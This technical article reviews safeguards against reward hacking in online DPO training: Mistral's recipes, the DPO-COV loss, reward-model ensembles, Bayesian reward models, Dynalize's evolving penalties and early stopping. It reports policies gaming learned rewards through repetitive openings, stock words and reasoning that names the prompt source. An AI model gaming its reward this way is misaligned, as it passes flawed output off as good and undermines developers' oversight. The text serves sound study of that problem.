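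## Which safeguards do developers add, and do they work?

Mistral adds several safeguards to online DPO and reports better chat quality as a result. It describes its recipe in two technical reports, but neither includes a test of whether the safeguards reduce reward hacking. Researchers have tested other measures more directly, though mostly with GRPO or PPO.

### The safeguards in Ministral 3

In *Ministral 3*, ordinary assistant models go through supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO. Reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then GRPO, then online DPO. In both cases, the policy samples two answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a pairwise reward model supplies soft labels.

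Soft labels help only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that an answer given an 80% chance of winning wins about 80% of the time. Mistral adjusts the reward model's temperature to improve its calibration. The usual method divides the log-odds by a constant T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55.

Calibration of this kind also changes the optimal policy. If p = σ((r₁ − r₂)/T), the soft-label optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(Tβ)), which has the same effect as multiplying β by T. In the earlier three-answer example, T = 2 turns β = 0.5 into β = 1, and the worthless answer's share falls from 42% to 8%. But dividing by T never changes which answer in a pair has the higher probability of being preferred, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher will still favour them. The probabilities may also become unreliable again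 as the policy's answers differ more from the pairs used for calibration.

Mistral also rescales the loss so that it depends less on β. Each pair's weight includes β as a factor, so a developer who cuts β from 0.1 to 0.01 to allow more drift also makes the first updates ten times weaker. Dividing the loss by β would remove that side effect, although *Ministral 3* doesn't give its exact formula. The rescaling protects against unstable training but doesn't obviously address the reward model's errors.

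Sometimes the policy repeats itself in an answer until it reaches the length limit. Mistral automatically marks such an answer as the loser, however the reward model would have ranked it. Style doesn't affect a rule like this, but the rule catches only faults that developers already know how to detect.

Fresh sampling makes the rule useful because a policy that tends to loop generates examples of looping that it can learn from. Mistral's researchers call the online version particularly important for reducing such artifacts. Their claim is about faults that the policy develops and the labels penalise, not faults that the reward model scores highly.

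The policy can also run tools while it writes. Otherwise, it would have to stop at the tool request or invent the result, and the reward model would rank answers unlike those users see. Mistral reports that running the tools improved the models' tool use.

For reasoning models, Mistral removes the reasoning text before the reward model reads the answers, so long or confident-looking reasoning can't directly influence the ranking. The reasoning can still change, because the policy writes it before the answer and the two influence each other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) reports an example from story writing with a GRPO variant. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model didn't explicitly score the reasoning.

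### Mistral's results

Reasoning models are often weaker in ordinary conversation, and Mistral added online DPO after GRPO to correct this. It reports that its 14- and 8-billion-parameter models improved substantially on every chat benchmark it tested. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so the company released the version trained with online DPO. Mistral also found this smallest model more sensitive to training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

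They also say online training matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO, but give no figures for this comparison. They didn't test the effect of removing each safeguard separately, so the gains can't be credited to calibration, the rule against loops or any other single step. They also didn't compare the learned reward with a gold reward during training.

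Mistral had already used online DPO for two speech models, which it describes in *Voxtral* (2025). The policy receives a recording and generates two answers at a temperature of 0.5. The reward model accepts only text, so Mistral replaces the recording with a transcript before the reward model ranks the answers. Mistral argues that a transcript is enough to judge meaning, style and factual consistency. However, a transcript doesn't convey the speaker's tone, and if it contains a mistake, the reward model may penalise an answer that is faithful to the recording.

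The table gives the models' results on Mistral's internal test of questions about recordings, and their word error rates when transcribing short English clips. Mini has 4.7 billion parameters and Small has 24.3 billion.

| Model and training | Answers judged helpful | Quality (0–5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Mini, offline DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 | 6.78% |
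| Mini, online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Small, supervised fine-tuning | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
| Small, offline DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 | 6.32% |
| Small, online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

A language model judged every answer ten times. Online DPO led offline DPO in the share of helpful answers by 0.7 points for Mini and 1.0 for Small, but both differences are well within the variation between those judgements. The quality grades rose more clearly, by 0.16 and 0.19 points, with a standard deviation of at most 0.08. But like the reward model, the judge worked from a transcript, so it would miss the same problems.

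Small became slightly worse at transcription after online DPO, and Mistral kept the supervised fine-tuned version as the default. This isn't necessarily reward hacking, since the skill may have declined because the reward didn't measure it. The regression shows why developers should also test skills outside the reward, since online DPO would have been the obvious choice for both models on the answer-quality scores alone.

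### Changing the loss

The simplest change to the DPO loss, which Sun and colleagues list as cDPO, replaces the hard label with a fixed probability c, such as 0.9, for every winner. Like the soft-label loss, it stops widening a pair's margin at a finite point, but it doesn't require calibrated probabilities or another model. However, near-ties and clear wins share the same target, so a small, consistent bias still gets as much weight as a real difference in quality.

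Chen and colleagues propose a more elaborate loss, DPO-COV, which addresses corrupted labels, over-optimisation and verbosity together. For a pair in a fixed dataset, it is

−log σ(m + ξ) + λξ − βη · log π(y_w|x)

where m = βΔ + ω(|y_w| − |y_l|), |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and λ, η and ω are settings. The number ξ estimates how much noise affected the label. The algorithm doesn't have to learn it, because the best value for each pair has a formula. If λ is below 1,

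ξ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − m)

The noise term ξ can account for a surprising label as a mistake, with a penalty of λ per unit of noise. Differentiating the loss shows that this caps the pair's weight at βλ. If λ is 1 or more, ξ is zero.

In the earlier example, the two answers are equally long and the policy has come to favour A over B by Δ = 20, with β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO gives a label for B a weight of 0.088 and a label for A a weight of 0.012. With λ = 0.7, the setting in the full version of DPO-COV, the weight for B falls to 0.070. With λ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues use when they test the noise term alone, both labels get 0.010, so a label that contradicts the policy has no more influence than one that agrees with it.

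Chen and colleagues prove that the policy gets closer to the best one as the number of pairs N grows, even if some labels are corrupt. Their error bound includes a term proportional to √(S/N), where S is the total size of the noise over all pairs. This term vanishes as N grows if errors are rare enough. But if a reward model's length bias shifts every comparison by 0.2 points, then S = 0.2N, and the term stays the same however much data the developer collects. A frozen reward model's most damaging errors tend to be consistent in this way, so the proof does not show that more data will overcome them.

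The length term in m increases the margin when the winner is longer, which weakens the update. With the researchers' settings, β = 0.05 and ω = 0.0005, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser gets about 2.5% less weight at the start of training than a winner of the same length as the loser. With hard labels, the length term can slow the move towards longer answers but never reverse it. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward scores before ranking is stronger, because it can make the shorter answer win.

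The last term in the loss addresses over-optimisation by training the policy to keep the preferred answers likely, which helps stop probability from moving to answers outside the dataset.

### DPO-COV with fresh answers

In the online version of DPO-COV, each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one, y_ref, from the reference model. The over-optimisation term changes sign and applies to y_ref, so it becomes +βη · log π(y_ref|x). This lowers the probability of familiar answers and encourages the policy to explore new ones, which is risky when the reward model is frozen.

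Comparing the policy with the reference model may also restore some of the saturation that ordinary online DPO loses. The average gap between the two answers' log-ratios is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)

so it grows with the policy's total drift. In the earlier padding example, pairing a 400-word answer from the policy with a 200-word answer from the reference model would lower the weight from 0.040 to 0.027. The disadvantage is that a much improved policy wins almost every comparison, so the labels no longer help it to choose between its own good answers.

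Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma. In the online runs, they trained for three rounds, used a learned pairwise reward model based on Llama 3 8B to label new pairs, and mixed those pairs with half of a fixed dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against a version of GPT-4.

| Loss | Offline, original labels | Offline, 25% of labels flipped | Online |
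|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV, all three terms | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |
| Noise term only | 7.04% | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| Over-optimisation term only | 5.50% | 5.92% | 6.23% |
| Length term only | 7.30% | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| Plain DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% | 4.92% |

DPO-COV has the highest online score, but it leads plain online DPO by only 1.3 points, or about ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The over-optimisation and length terms each did worse than plain online DPO when used alone. When a quarter of the offline labels were flipped, the noise term alone did best, as its design would suggest.

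These runs combine online DPO with a learned reward model, so they are more relevant here than tests with PPO. But they measure final quality and don't track a gold reward as the learned reward rises. They also provide little evidence about verbosity, because only the offline runs have published lengths, and in those every version wrote slightly shorter answers than the starting model. DPO-COV needs no additional model and almost no extra computation. Its main drawback is that it adds three settings to tune, which Chen and colleagues chose by searching for the best values on held-out preference data.

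### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that an answer has to exploit errors in more than one of them to win, but whether this works depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose three models score a hacked answer 5, 1 and 0 and an honest one 2, 2 and 1.8. The hacked answer wins if the developer averages the scores, 2.0 to 1.93, but the honest one wins if the developer uses each answer's lowest score, 1.8 to 0. Taking the lowest score requires the models to share a scale, so developers first have to remove each model's arbitrary offset for the prompt, for instance by subtracting the model's score for a reference answer.

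With soft labels, averaging the models' probabilities also reduces the weight on pairs where the models disagree. If three models give the first answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.65. With β = 0.1, the pair's initial weight is 0.015, less than a third of its weight with a hard label. Averaging does not remove a bias that all three models share, such as a preference for longer answers.

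Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. PPO experiments by Dai and colleagues support this conclusion, because some runs over-optimised despite combining four reward models. Neither result shows how much an ensemble would help online DPO, where disagreement between the models matters only if it changes the preference label.

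Ensembles also need more memory and computation. Using four reward models instead of one raises the earlier memory estimate for online DPO from about 160 gigabytes to about 208. Developers have to train all four models and score each answer with every one of them.

### A reward model that measures its own uncertainty

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to get a measure of uncertainty from a single network. An ordinary reward model converts an answer into thousands of internal features and takes a weighted sum of them. Their model, BNRM, calculates the score as

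r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Here θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and Φ_k is the factor's weight, which is the same for every answer. Neither can be negative, and the training objective favours values close to zero, so only a few factors should affect each score. The network outputs a probability distribution for each θ_k, and each Φ_k also has a distribution, so the score has a spread as well as an average.

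Duan and colleagues expect this structure to separate real signs of quality from superficial ones, such as length, and to reduce the weight on the superficial ones. This should work for patterns that appear in the data by accident, but it is less likely to work for a bias that most annotators share. If most annotators prefer longer responses, for example, a factor for length would help predict their labels, so training would tend to keep it.

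The researchers report that BNRM substantially reduced over-optimisation and performed better on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives. They designed it for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, but an online DPO trainer could also use its uncertainty estimates. If the score gap between two answers has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3, averaging the preference probability over that spread gives about 0.72, compared with 0.88 from the mean gap alone. A soft label would give this pair less weight as a result, while a hard label would usually stay the same. BNRM adds only a small output layer, so it needs far less memory than an ensemble.

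### Penalties that change during training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores as new hacks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduces a system called Dynalize, which works in a loop:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for bad habits among the answers that training is reinforcing.
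2. It describes a new habit as a penalty, such as asking several questions at once. The system keeps the penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list of penalties. Each match subtracts 0.5 from the answer's reward.
4. The system removes a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps on two tasks, writing counselling replies and short stories. They used a GRPO variant with 16 answers per prompt. An external benchmark, scored by another language model, served as the gold reward. The late scores are averages over checkpoints between steps 150 and 200.

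| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, late | With penalties, best | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (scale of 1–6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (scale of 0–100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the learned reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. The policy also became repetitive, and by the end about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties didn't remove all such habits, but they kept the benchmark scores higher on both tasks. For counselling, the same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges also scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training.

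The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data to target the habits they had found. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly with different habits. The new model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so test accuracy did not indicate that the new model could still be hacked.

Penalties may be less effective in online DPO with hard labels. If two penalties lower an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.0, the answer still beats one that scores 1.5, and the update has the same weight as before. In the GRPO variant, the penalties lower the answer's advantage even if it remains the best in its group. An online DPO trainer would need larger penalties, soft labels or a rule like Mistral's that makes certain answers lose whatever their scores.

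Dynalize's main overhead is a language-model check on every answer, which meant 512 checks per step in these experiments. The large model that proposes penalties runs in the background, so it doesn't hold up training. Dynalize can't prevent a hack from starting, because it can detect one only after it appears in the policy's answers.

### Stopping early and limiting the rounds

In the same experiments, stopping training at the right time would have achieved much of Dynalize's benefit. On the counselling task, the best checkpoint trained without penalties scored 0.30 points higher than the late ones, which is two-thirds of Dynalize's advantage late in training. For stories, early stopping would have recovered 2.9 of the 4.8 points. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

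Early stopping needs no change to the algorithm, so developers can use it as easily with online DPO as with GRPO. Evaluation is the expensive part, because developers need people or an independent judge to compare the checkpoints. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that longer training could bring. On both tasks, the best checkpoint with penalties beat the best one without them.

Iterative DPO uses a cruder limit, a small fixed number of rounds. This gives the policy fewer chances to build on the reward model's mistakes and avoids sampling at every step. But each round can still change the policy a lot. Over Liu, Zhou and colleagues' three rounds, answer length grew fourfold. Sun and colleagues tested iterative training only with the gold reward, so their results don't show how much this limit helps.

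### When to update the reference model

Keeping the original reference model requires no extra resources. Refreshing it after each of m rounds can have the same effect as dividing β by m, but developers can compensate by raising β. If soft-label training converged in every round, three rounds at β = 0.3 would match a single round at β = 0.1.

Calibration has the opposite effect. If the developer also divides the reward model's log-odds by T, the effective β becomes βT/m, or about 0.067 for β = 0.1, T = 2 and m = 3 rounds. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 can therefore allow very different amounts of drift.

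Neither Liu, Zhou and colleagues nor Lanchantin and colleagues compared the two schedules under the same learned reward model while tracking a gold reward, so their experiments don't show which schedule is safer.
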